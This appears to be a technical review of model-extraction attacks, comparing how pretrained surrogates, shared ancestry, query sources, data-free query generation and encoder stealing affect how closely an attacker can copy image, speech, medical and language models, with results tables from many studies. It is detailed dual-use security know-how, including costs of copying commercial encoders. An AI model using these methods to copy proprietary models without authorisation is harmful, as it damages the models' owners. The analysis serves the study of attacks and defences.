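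The choice of queries also starts to matter. With 1,536 film-review queries, the copied head agreed with the fine-tuned BERT-base classifier on 81% of SST2 reviews and 89% of nonsense strings. With the same number of nonsense queries, it agreed on 90% of other nonsense strings but only 63% of SST2 reviews.

A surrogate fine-tuned in the usual way does better because its backbone can change too. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues present the 83% fidelity on SST2 as about 10 points below the best existing attack, but with 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. That looks less impressive beside their later experiment, in which such a surrogate, built on BERT-base, reached 91.6% fidelity against a similar victim with just 1,536 Wikipedia queries.

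They also combined the two methods in a hybrid attack. The attacker fine-tunes a surrogate, then discards its head and solves for a new one, using the surrogate's backbone in place of the public one. This needs no extra queries. With a budget of a tenth of the victim's training set, the new head improved accuracy in 16 of 18 combinations of model and task, but never by more than 3 points. At smaller budgets, it was usually no better or worse. Once the victim's backbone has been fine-tuned, solving for the head adds little, and the surrogate is useful mainly for learning how the backbone changed.

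### Can a shared start help by itself?

Starting from the victim's ancestor might make those changes easier to learn. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested an extreme case in which the copier has almost nothing but a shared start. They trained a small "teacher" network on handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that were not used in training. They then took a "student" network with the same random starting weights and trained it on random noise alone, to match only the teacher's three extra outputs.

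The student then classified 54.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training had included no images of digits, and its digit outputs had not been trained.

Chauhan and Shah propose that the shared start gives both networks nearly the same output layer, so both map hidden features to outputs in much the same way. To match the teacher's extra outputs, the student has to change its earlier layers much as the teacher did, and its untrained digit outputs can then use the changed features. In a test of this explanation, freezing the student's first layer cut its accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer cut it only to 38.2%.

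The effect disappears if the teacher moves too far from the shared start, which happens when it trains at a high learning rate:

| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.9% | 56.8% |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 49.9% |
| 0.003 | 96.6% | 27.5% |
| 0.01 | 94.8% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the teacher still recognises digits well, but the student learns nothing from it. Similarly, in the BERT results, sharing the victim's ancestry helps less when the victim is trained more heavily.

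A shared start may not help when queries are better than random noise, as most attackers' queries are. Jagielski and colleagues copied a FashionMNIST classifier using pictures of clothes as queries. Surrogates that started from the victim's initial random weights reached 93.1% fidelity, and those that started from different random weights reached 93.4%.

Both experiments started from random weights. A victim built on public pretrained weights probably stays closer to its starting weights, since developers often fine-tune at a low learning rate to preserve what the model has learned. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied pretrained language models, mostly versions of the small model Pythia-160M. They fine-tuned a teacher to prefer a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on them. They then counted the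 runs in which the student's preference for that animal was stronger than in any control run.

| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Random starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
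| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference sometimes transfers between models that share neither architecture nor pretraining text, so a common ancestor isn't necessary. But it transfers far more strongly when both models descend from the same pretrained weights than when they share only an architecture and pretraining text.

These students learned from the teacher's text, which is equivalent to hard labels. Tang and colleagues also tried a form of soft labels, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token (a word or piece of a word). The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built on a different model had more effect than one built on the student's own, so shared ancestry was no longer a consistent advantage when each answer carried more information.

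It's hard to know how far this applies to extraction, because a slight preference for bears is much less to copy than the ability to classify birds, and the training text was deliberately unrelated to that preference.

### Victims trained from scratch

Atli and colleagues tested the Knockoff Nets attack on victim models trained from scratch. They first replicated the original experiments, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs as queries. Their relative accuracy was close to the original on Caltech-256 (0.97× against 0.96×) and on birds (0.91× against 0.89×), but lower on eye disease (0.75× against 0.82×).

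They then added two tasks, CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes. For each task, they attacked a ResNet-34 victim fine-tuned from ImageNet weights and a smaller victim trained from scratch. All the surrogates started from ImageNet weights and received soft labels.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, pretrained ResNet-34 | 98.1% | 94.8% (0.97×) | 90.1% (0.92×) |
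| Traffic signs, 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% (0.59×) | 56.2% (0.61×) |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-34 | 94.6% | 88.2% (0.93×) | 82.9% (0.87×) |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% (0.73×) | 64.7% (0.76×) |

The drop from 0.97× to 0.59× looks like strong evidence for the ancestry explanation. Zhang and colleagues cite this result alongside their own Caltech-256 ablation and conclude that shared pretrained weights give the attacker "significant prior knowledge" of the victim, beyond good features. But their ablation can't separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of general features, because the surrogate without ImageNet weights lacked both.

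Atli and colleagues' comparison has a different problem, which is that the two victims for each task differed in several ways besides their starting weights:

- The victims trained from scratch had 5 or 9 layers instead of 34, so their architecture no longer matched the ResNet-34 surrogate's.
- They trained with a different optimiser (Adam instead of SGD) and a much lower initial learning rate.
- They were 7 to 10 points less accurate.
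- They probably took images of 32 × 32 pixels, while the pretrained victims took 224 × 224. If so, they received the ImageNet queries with about a fiftieth of the pixels.

A mismatch in architecture can by itself greatly reduce a surrogate's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues copied three FashionMNIST victims with white-noise queries and surrogates that started from random weights. Against a LeNet victim, a LeNet surrogate reached 62.6% accuracy, while the best surrogate with a different architecture reached 25.1%. The matching surrogate was the most accurate for all three victims, although Zhang and colleagues write that matching the victim's architecture isn't best without pretraining.

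The VGG-16 column gives a rough idea of how much exact ancestry contributes. VGG-16 can't share weights with a ResNet-34, although both learned from ImageNet. VGG-16 is 1.7 points ahead of ResNet-34 against the traffic-sign victim trained from scratch, where neither surrogate shares the victim's weights, but 4.7 points behind against the pretrained victim. This 6.4-point swing favours the surrogate with the same architecture and ancestor as the victim. The equivalent swing on CIFAR-10 is 8.6 points. These advantages are much smaller than the 40 and 27 points that the ResNet-34 surrogate loses when the victim has no pretraining.

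Something else must account for most of the loss, possibly the quality of the victim's answers. A victim that started from ImageNet weights has features for dogs, furniture and landscapes, so its answers to ImageNet photographs can vary in informative ways. A network trained only on traffic signs may give similar answers to most of those photographs. In that case, the victim's pretraining would help the attacker whether or not the surrogate had the same ancestor. One could test this by attacking a victim pretrained on a different broad collection of images.

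The CIFAR-10 figures also need some caution. In a separate test of soft against hard labels, Atli and colleagues report 71.1% for a surrogate trained on full soft labels from the same pretrained victim, 17 points below the 88.2% in the table. They don't explain the difference. The traffic-sign surrogate differed by only 2.4 points between the two tests, so its comparison is more dependable.

Atli and colleagues didn't train any surrogates from random weights, so their results don't show whether pretraining helped against the victims that weren't pretrained. But pretrained surrogates beat randomly initialised ones against such victims in both the Knockoff Nets supplement and Oliynyk and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attacks.

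Oliynyk and colleagues queried their victims with CIFAR-10 images, whereas Atli and colleagues used ImageNet photographs. A victim trained from scratch isn't hard to copy with the right queries, and the attack may work poorly only when the queries are irrelevant and the surrogate and victim also share no ancestry.

### Choosing a different public backbone

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, kept the victim the same and changed the surrogate's ancestor. Their victims were image classifiers, all built on the same vision transformer, ViT-Base, pretrained on ImageNet-21K. They were adapted with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to some of the layers, so they lie somewhere between the frozen and the fully fine-tuned victims above.

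One set of surrogates used the same backbone. The other used a ViT-Base with different weights, pretrained on the smaller, standard ImageNet with MAE, a method that trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images. Each attack had 10,000 queries, which were either general web photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, or images that a public image generator had made from the victim's class names.

| Task and victim's accuracy | Web photographs, same backbone | Web photographs, different backbone | Generated images, same backbone | Generated images, different backbone |
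|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 88.09% | 70.95% | 6.77% | 75.35% | 45.70% |
| Caltech-256, 94.47% | 85.69% | 41.34% | 87.62% | 51.75% |
| Indoor scenes, 85.52% | 79.18% | 41.79% | 82.38% | 59.18% |
| Food, 91.07% | 82.53% | 14.47% | 79.00% | 43.16% |
| Flowers, 98.66% | 76.24% | 14.16% | 93.74% | 59.29% |

The attacker who used the wrong backbone did far worse on every task. (The paper's abstract mentions success rates of up to 96.60% "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from a surrogate with the victim's backbone. The best result with a different one was 76.09%.)

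More relevant queries narrowed the average gap between the two backbones, from 55 points with web photographs to 32 with generated images. Wang and colleagues also trained surrogates with the second backbone on the victim's own training images. These surrogates matched the victim's answers more closely on images from the task than on unrelated photographs. Two backbones with different histories would plausibly differ most on inputs that neither model has adapted to, which are the inputs a Knockoff Nets attacker sends.

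These gaps are too large to attribute to ancestry alone, because the second backbone may be worse for this task. It had less pretraining data and a different training method, and LoRA leaves little room to correct poor features. A classifier trained on the second backbone with LoRA and the true labels would be a useful control, but it is missing. If that classifier also did badly on birds, the surrogate's 6.77% would mostly reflect weak features.

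Wang and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, who found that soft labels made shared ancestry less important. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, soft labels helped more when the surrogate shared the victim's ancestry. Switching from soft to hard labels lowered the same-backbone surrogate's accuracy on birds from 75.35% to 67.00%. With the different backbone, hard labels made little consistent difference, and on Caltech-256 they raised accuracy from 51.75% to 56.69%.

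A cleaner experiment would use two public backbones, A and B, for both victims and surrogates. Write $S_{AB}$ for the score of a surrogate built on B that copies a victim built on A. The gain from matching ancestry is then

$$\frac{(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})}{2}$$

Each backbone appears once as a surrogate on either side of the minus sign, so any fixed advantage one has over the other cancels, as does any fixed difference in how easy the victims are to copy. The earlier pairings of BERT-large and BERT-base happen to have this design, and they give a gain of about 2 points on both MNLI and SQuAD. Since both versions of BERT had the same pretraining text, this gain comes from sharing the victim's exact pretrained weights and architecture. A better ancestor can help more than a matching one, as when XLNet surrogates copied a BERT-large victim more accurately than BERT-large surrogates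 did.

These experiments support the feature explanation as the more general one, because pretraining helps even when the victim has a different ancestor or none. The benefit of shared ancestry can range from almost nothing to a perfect copy, depending on how much the provider changed the public weights and which queries the attacker can make. Shared ancestry seems to help most when the backbone has barely changed or the queries have little to do with the task. Training from scratch may therefore make a Knockoff Nets attack much harder, but it could offer little protection against an attacker with a few thousand relevant images.

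### Identifying a victim's ancestor

Knowing the ancestor clearly helps against a lightly adapted victim, and Jagielski and colleagues list the ancestor among the things an attacker may know. Researchers have also studied whether an outsider can identify the ancestor from the victim's answers. Much of this work is for people who publish models and want to know who is using them.

*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a way to identify the pretrained model behind an image classifier using only hard labels and a list of candidate models. For each candidate, the investigator prepares pairs of inputs that should produce similar outputs in any classifier built on that model. If the unknown classifier gives paired inputs the same label, it probably uses that candidate. The method is designed for classifiers that copy the early layers of a public model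 and train only the later ones, which is also when an attacker gains most from knowing the ancestor.

For language models, *Matching Pairs* (2023) defines the problem as matching each fine-tuned model to one of a known set of base models, usually by querying it and reading its responses. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) describes such a contest. Several teams built automated statistical methods, but the most successful contestants worked by hand, noticing similarities between outputs and using the base models' public documentation.

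Statistical tests for whether one model descends from another have since become very sensitive. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on language models' tendency to remember text from late in their training better than text from early on. If one model descends from another, the likelihoods it gives to passages from the original training data should correlate with the order in which the original model saw them. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance with a probability of at most about one in 100 million. The test requires the base model's training order, which many developers don't publish.

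The test in *Stemma* (2026) needs only ordinary text from the model under investigation and the next-token logits of the suspected ancestor, which anyone can compute if that model's weights are public. It assumes that the provider isn't trying to evade the test by filtering queries or altering responses. Other methods need access that an outside attacker wouldn't have. For example, *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes REEF, which compares the activations in the two models' hidden layers.

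An attacker may not need any of these tests. The attacker can train surrogates from several public backbones on the same transfer set and keep the one that best predicts a few of the victim's answers held back from training. If the right backbone is among those tried, not knowing the ancestor adds computing time but few queries.

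## When do general features fall short, and what do domain-specific ones add?

An attacker who wants to copy a chest X-ray classifier separately chooses which images the surrogate is pretrained on and which images to send the victim as queries. Either set can be everyday photographs or medical images. Medical images are domain-specific data in both roles, but only the queries reveal how this particular victim behaves.

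General-purpose weights and queries can be enough to copy a specialised classifier. Atli and colleagues closely copied their traffic-sign classifier using ImageNet weights for the copy and photographs as queries, although ImageNet has no matching categories. Their copy of the eye-disease classifier was much weaker, which could be because of the weights, the queries or both.

Three other studies used domain-specific data to pretrain the surrogate, to query the target model, or both. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025) copied two ultrasound classifiers, using ultrasound images as queries and surrogates that started from ImageNet weights. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) copied a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, using everyday photographs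 as queries and trying both a general and a medical surrogate. *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used recorded speech for both pretraining and queries.

| | General queries | Domain-specific queries |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | Atli and colleagues: traffic signs 0.97×, birds 0.91×, eye disease 0.75×. Shen and colleagues: X-ray reports 0.60× | Raj and colleagues: gallbladder disease 0.73× to 0.85×, lung disease 0.71× |
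| Domain-specific pretraining | Shen and colleagues: X-ray reports 0.79× | Hsu and colleagues: three speech tasks 0.89× to 0.98×. No medical study found |

Only the two X-ray figures are directly comparable, because they come from the same experiment. Both are ratios of scores for medical content, not of accuracies. The other figures in the table differ in task, budget and type of answer.

For eye disease, unsuitable queries seem to explain much of the shortfall. In Knockoff Nets, the surrogate with the same ImageNet weights did clearly better when the queries were the victim's own retina images (0.93×) than when they were ImageNet photographs (0.82×).

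### Queries that don't suit the victim

Atli and colleagues also tried the reverse mismatch, querying their other four victims with retina images. The resulting surrogates were 3.9% to 41.9% accurate, compared with 70.9% to 94.8% when the queries were ImageNet photographs. All of these surrogates started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining didn't make up for very poor queries. Retina images look much alike, and a classifier of birds or traffic signs probably produces similar outputs for most of them.

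Even a varied collection of images can cover some classes poorly. When Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 ImageNet photographs to their CIFAR-10 victim, it labelled relatively few of them "deer" or "horse". The surrogate was weakest on those two classes, with 84% accuracy on deer against the victim's 95%, and 79% on horses against 96%. On cats and dogs it was three or four points behind the victim.

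Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, compared several query sources more systematically. One victim classified CIFAR-10 photographs and the other read digits in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs from Google Street View. Each attack used up to 50,000 different images and soft labels:

| Queries | CIFAR-10 victim, 95.5% accurate | SVHN victim, 96.2% accurate |
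|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 93.5% | Not reported |
| SVHN house numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

The CIFAR-10 surrogate never exceeded 66.6% accuracy when trained on house-number images, whatever training settings the researchers tried, and when trained on noise it did no better than guessing. CIFAR-100 images worked well, but they are an unusually close substitute because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same larger collection. The digit reader was easy to copy with almost any queries. Truong and colleagues conclude that similar queries matter most when the victim's task is complex.

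No pretrained weights are mentioned for the surrogates, so these figures don't show how much better starting weights would have helped. Pretraining can apparently compensate for off-topic queries if they are varied, judging by the 32-point gain in the Knockoff Nets supplement, but the retina experiment suggests that it can't when the queries are nearly all alike.

### Generating queries instead of collecting them

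In data-free extraction, the attacker has no images and trains a second network, a generator, to make them. Truong and colleagues alternate between training the generator to produce images on which the victim's and surrogate's outputs differ, and training the surrogate to match the victim's outputs on newly generated images. The generated images don't look like photographs of anything.

Training the generator is expensive because the attacker can't see inside the victim. To find out how a change to an image would affect the disagreement, the attacker has to query the victim with the image and with slightly altered versions of it. If each round has $n_S$ surrogate steps and $n_G$ generator steps, and each generator step tries $m$ alterations, the share of queries that train the surrogate is

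$$r = \frac{n_S}{n_S + (m+1)\,n_G}$$

With the paper's settings of 5, 1 and 1, this is 5/7, so about 29% of the budget goes on the generator.

The attack took 2 million queries to reach 95.2% accuracy on SVHN (0.99×) and 20 million to reach 88.1% on CIFAR-10 (0.92×). At the $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Tramèr and colleagues recorded, 20 million queries would cost $10,000. An attacker with 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs would get a more accurate copy for $25.

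Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) present an attack called E3 in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*. Against a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, E3 reached 94.37% with 100,000 queries, while their rerun of Truong and colleagues' attack reached 40.61% with 20 million.

The saving in queries is real, but the 50-point lead depends on a rerun that did far worse than the original. Truong and colleagues had reported 88.1% with the same budget against a ResNet-34, about 6 points below the 94.01% that E3 scored against its own ResNet-34 victim. They warn that accuracy can be sensitive to training settings, which may explain the rerun's low score. They had similar trouble reproducing a rival data-free attack, reaching only 45.6% at best.

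"Data-free" also means different things for the two attacks. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean that the attacker has no images from the victim's task. E3 queries the victim with real ImageNet photographs, so it is much closer to Knockoff Nets than to an attack that generates its own images.

In the part of E3 that Zhu and colleagues call "low-resolution pretraining", the surrogate trains on the victim's answers using reduced 24 × 24 crops of the query images, then on the same answers at the full 32 × 32. This isn't pretraining in the usual sense, because it uses no other dataset, and the paper doesn't report pretrained weights for the surrogate. The low-resolution stage raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 in the data-free experiments and lowered it by 0.4 to 2.6 points on CIFAR-100.

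E3 uses one pretrained model, but only to choose queries. A text encoder compares the names of ImageNet's categories with those of the victim's classes, and the attack takes more photographs from the closest categories. The attacker must therefore know what the victim's outputs mean, which Knockoff Nets doesn't assume. This selection method improved accuracy by just 0.37 points over choosing ImageNet photographs at random.

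The softening that Hinton and colleagues used probably contributes more. With a temperature $\tau$, an attacker can apply it directly to the victim's probabilities $p_k$:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of $\tau = 10$ changes output probabilities of 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001 to about 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, E3 without its low-resolution stage reached 94.11% and Knockoff Nets reached 91.56%, each with 50,000 in-distribution queries.

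E3 is therefore good evidence for using real photographs and softened labels, but it isn't evidence for using a pretrained surrogate. If its surrogates started from random weights, it shows that an attacker with 100,000 queries doesn't need pretraining for a task as easy as CIFAR-10.

### General weights on ultrasound images

One victim in Raj and colleagues' study diagnosed gallbladder cancer from ultrasound images with 90.16% accuracy. Its developers had trained it on a dataset of only 1,255 images from 218 patients. The attacker had about 15,800 frames from public ultrasound videos, sent 5,000 of them to the victim, and received hard labels.

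A ResNet-50 surrogate trained with the random version of Knockoff Nets reached 66.39% accuracy and 71.31% fidelity. DeiT, a vision transformer, reached 71.31% accuracy and 74.59% fidelity. Raj and colleagues' method, QueryWise, uses this first surrogate to label the frames they hadn't queried, then trains a new surrogate on both the queried and the newly labeled frames. The new surrogate starts from ImageNet weights, but the paper doesn't say which weights the first one started from. With QueryWise, DeiT reached 77.05% on both measures.

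They emphasise that the surrogate beat two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%, but the victim was still 13 points better than the surrogate. The reported percentages fit a test set of 122 images, so the 5.7 points QueryWise added to DeiT's accuracy would amount to seven images.

A second victim model distinguished COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs with 89.91% accuracy. On this victim, QueryWise slightly lowered the surrogate's accuracy, from 65.97% to 63.87%, and raised its fidelity by less than a point.

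Querying with the right kind of scan therefore didn't guarantee a close copy. The attacker had few queries, hard labels and general pretrained weights, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Raj and colleagues didn't include a surrogate pretrained on ultrasound images, which would have tested whether the weights were the problem.

### A medical surrogate

Shen and colleagues compared general and medical starting points for the surrogate. The victim model, CheXagent, writes reports on chest X-rays in ordinary medical prose. The general surrogate was IDEFICS, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on images and text from many fields. The medical surrogate was CheXagent with its medically trained language model replaced by the ordinary public one.

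The attacker queried the victim with small everyday photographs from CIFAR-100. Given a photograph of a mushroom, for example, CheXagent tends to write a short, repetitive radiology report without any sign of disease. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested their own attack, ADA-Steal, which uses a separate language model to write varied descriptions of abnormal X-rays. It then slightly alters each photograph so that the surrogate's report more closely matches one of those descriptions. The attacker sends the altered photographs to the victim, which often responds with more varied reports. The attacker was limited to 1,500 queries in total.

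The table gives two scores on each of two collections of real X-rays, MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray. RadGraph measures how well the medical findings in a report match those in a radiologist's, and BERTScore measures how similar the wording is.

| Model | RadGraph, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph, IU X-Ray | BERTScore, MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore, IU X-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 20.7 | 26.1 | 53.0 | 58.7 |
| General surrogate, no queries | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
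| General, Knockoff Nets | 12.5 | 14.0 | 45.3 | 48.1 |
| General, ADA-Steal | 15.6 | 19.4 | 49.0 | 52.9 |
| Medical surrogate, no queries | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medical, Knockoff Nets | 16.3 | 22.0 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Medical, ADA-Steal | 18.7 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 52.5 |

Shen and colleagues see no clear winner between the surrogates, but the medical surrogate is ahead on medical content in all four comparisons, by 3 to 8 points, and usually slightly behind on wording. This would make sense if medical pretraining helps a model recognise findings in an X-ray, while any capable language model can pick up the style of a report.

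Better queries also helped, though less than using a medical surrogate. With the general surrogate, switching from Knockoff Nets to ADA-Steal raised the RadGraph scores by 3.1 and 5.4 points. With Knockoff Nets, switching from the general surrogate to the medical one raised them by 3.8 and 8.0 points.

However, the medical surrogate is also closely related to the victim model, so its advantage comes from both domain-specific pretraining and their shared origin. A fairer test would use a surrogate that someone else had pretrained on X-rays.

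In a comparison that used weaker alterations, the general surrogate scored higher when ADA-Steal started from everyday photographs than when it started from real chest X-rays (14.1 versus 7.9 on RadGraph for MIMIC-CXR). Shen and colleagues attribute the lower score to the alterations, which distort X-rays that were already suitable. They don't report a test with unaltered X-rays, so we can't conclude that photographs make better queries.

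### Pretraining on speech

The clearest measurement of how much pretraining in the right domain reduces the number of queries comes from speech. Hsu and colleagues copied HuBERT Base and WavLM Base+, two general-purpose speech models that turn a recording into features. They measured queries in hours of audio. Their surrogate was a small network that started either from random weights or from weights they had pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled audiobook recordings. They drew the queries from the same recordings.

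To score a surrogate, they froze it and trained small models on its features for four tasks. These were recognising keywords, identifying what a speaker wants, recognising emotions, and working out who is speaking when. The last task has an error rate, so lower is better. These are the results with WavLM Base+ as the victim and randomly chosen queries:

| Task | Start | No queries | 0.1 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | Victim |
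|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Random | – | 81.50% | 88.93% | 93.02% | 97.37% |
| | Pretrained | 92.41% | 93.22% | 93.51% | 94.35% | |
| Intent | Random | – | 60.77% | 78.01% | 86.45% | 99.00% |
| | Pretrained | 77.91% | 78.30% | 87.77% | 91.48% | |
| Emotion | Random | – | 55.18% | 58.00% | 61.55% | 68.65% |
| | Pretrained | 57.70% | 59.41% | 61.56% | 61.95% | |
| Who is speaking (error) | Random | – | 12.46% | 10.48% | 7.56% | 3.50% |
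| | Pretrained | 7.86% | 9.62% | 7.31% | 7.52% | |

On all four tasks, the pretrained surrogate did at least as well with one hour of queries as the randomly initialised one did with ten. With HuBERT as the victim, the pretrained surrogate with one hour was ahead on intent and within about 0.1 points on the other three. Pretraining therefore reduced the queries needed by a factor of roughly ten. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because Hsu and colleagues made training length proportional to the amount of audio, so a surrogate with one hour of queries had a tenth as many training steps as one with ten hours. Longer training might have helped the randomly initialised surrogate.

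Before querying a victim model, the pretrained surrogate already scored 92.41% on the keyword task. Six minutes of queries to WavLM raised that score by less than a point, and six minutes of queries to HuBERT made the surrogate worse on all four tasks. At the smallest budget, nearly all of the surrogate's performance came from pretraining.

Hsu and colleagues also tried English newspaper readings and a Mandarin corpus as queries. The original audiobooks usually worked best, but the Mandarin recordings did about as well for identifying the speaker, a task that depends less on language.

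This study compares speech pretraining with no pretraining. It doesn't include a surrogate pretrained on other kinds of sound, so it can't show how much of the tenfold saving depends on pretraining on speech in particular.

### When the victim returns features

The speech models are encoders, which return features instead of answers to a task. Companies sell access to encoders for images and text, and customers train their own small classifiers on the features. A soft label for ten classes contains only nine independent numbers, while an encoder built on ResNet-18 returns 512 numbers for any image.

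In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) compared attacking a CIFAR-10 classifier through its hard labels with attacking its encoder through the features it outputs. With CIFAR-10 images as queries, fidelity was 71.2% from labels and 78.5% from features. With house numbers as queries, it was 19.2% from labels and 50.7% from features. Features helped more when the queries were unsuitable. No CIFAR-10 class fits a house number, but its features still reveal how the encoder responds to edges, colours and shapes.

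This comparison somewhat favours the attack on the encoder, because that attacker has labelled examples that the other one lacks. Sha and colleagues used them to train a final layer for the CIFAR-10 task, which turned the copied encoder into a classifier.

They also developed an attack called Cont-Steal. An ordinary attack moves the surrogate's features for each image closer to the victim's features for that image. Cont-Steal also pushes them away from the features of other images, so the victim's answer for one image helps to position the surrogate's features for all the others. Against one encoder, with queries from a different dataset, this raised fidelity from 47.9% to 84.1%.

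Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, reduced the number of queries by exploiting how developers train these encoders. The usual method teaches an encoder to return similar features for a picture and for altered copies of it, for example flipped or recoloured ones. An attacker can therefore query the original once and reuse the answer for every altered copy:

$$L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[d\big(V(x_i), S(x_i)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(V(x_i), S(A(x_i))\big)\Big]$$

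Here $d$ is the distance between two lists of features, $A$ is a random alteration, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered copies. This version takes 2,500 queries for 2,500 images, whereas also querying every altered copy over 100 passes would take 252,500.

The surrogates started from random weights, and the queries were ImageNet photographs. With 2,500 to 5,250 queries, classifiers built on the copied encoders were at least 98% as accurate as those built on the originals. The source of the queries made little difference. For the encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a traffic-sign classifier built on the copy scored 78.8% with CIFAR-10 queries and 79.4% with ImageNet queries.

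These budgets are far below those for copying classifiers from random weights, but the test is also more lenient because each final classifier trained on tens of thousands of correctly labelled images, which can make up for defects in the features. On house numbers, the copies supported better classifiers than the originals did, at 73.5% against 57.0% in one case, so the copied features can't have been especially faithful there. Easy tasks are an even weaker test of a copy. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) reports that 200,000 queries to an ImageNet encoder produced a copy that supported 90.5% accuracy on FashionMNIST, against 91.9% for the original. Ahamed and colleagues' basic CNN reached about 91% on that task from random weights, without copying an encoder.

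A more demanding example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Liu and colleagues copied its image encoder using about 113,000 unlabelled photographs and 54 hours on one graphics processor. Classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original on all four test tasks. The team also copied a commercial encoder from Clarifai for $16.

An attacker who targets an encoder wants pretrained features, so a public encoder is both a possible starting point for the attack and an alternative to it. Copying an encoder is most worthwhile on tasks where public encoders are still weak. In the speech results, the pretrained surrogate had 0.95× WavLM's keyword accuracy before the first query, and ten hours of queries raised that only to 0.97×. On intent, the same ten hours raised the surrogate's accuracy from 0.79× to 0.92× WavLM's.

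## What does a pretrained start do for copying generative language models?

Chatbots answer in text, as the chest X-ray model did. To copy one, attackers usually start with an open-weight model, a language model whose developer has published its parameters. This surrogate can write, and often translate, program and answer factual questions, before the attacker sends any queries. The attacker needs the victim's answers only to teach the surrogate what it lacks, and the number of answers needed depends on what that is.

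### Training on text

A language model writes one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$, the victim returns a sequence of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The attacker trains the surrogate to predict each of these tokens from the prompt and the victim's earlier tokens. Over $B$ queries, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i}\log S(y_{i,j}\mid x_i, y_{i,<j})$$

where $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th answer and $S(\cdot)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the victim's next token. This is the hard-label cross-entropy used for classifiers, applied once per token. If an answer has three tokens and the surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is $-(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8) \approx 1.02$. About two-thirds of that comes from the first token, where the surrogate was least sure.

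A soft label would contain the victim's probability for every token in its vocabulary, at every position. Providers often hide these probabilities or return only a few of them. But a 300-token answer contains 300 hard labels, so one query to a chatbot can provide a surrogate with much more training signal than one query to a classifier.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token answers, nearly all of them gibberish. A pretrained surrogate already gives the gibberish almost no probability, so training on the victim's answers only has to change how the surrogate distributes probability among sensible replies. A randomly initialised surrogate would also have to learn the language itself from the transfer set.

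That is probably why none of the experiments below includes a surrogate with random weights. Without one, we can't calculate how many queries pretraining saves, which we could do for images. The closest substitutes are the surrogate's score before any training on the victim's answers and comparisons between different pretrained models.

### What a few thousand answers can teach

Suppose an attacker collects 5,000 answers from a chatbot that always replies in one short phrase. The surrogate then has 5,000 examples of the same formatting rule. Facts don't repeat in this way. If the victim can state a million facts that the surrogate can't, and each answer contains two of them, the transfer set covers at most 1% of those facts. Training on who sang one song also doesn't help the surrogate name the singer of another.

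Narrow skills are more like formats than facts. Translating Java into C#, for example, relies on a limited set of recurring correspondences.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argue in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring out what it already knows. They add that training a surrogate on answers beyond its knowledge could be harmful, because it may teach the surrogate to guess.

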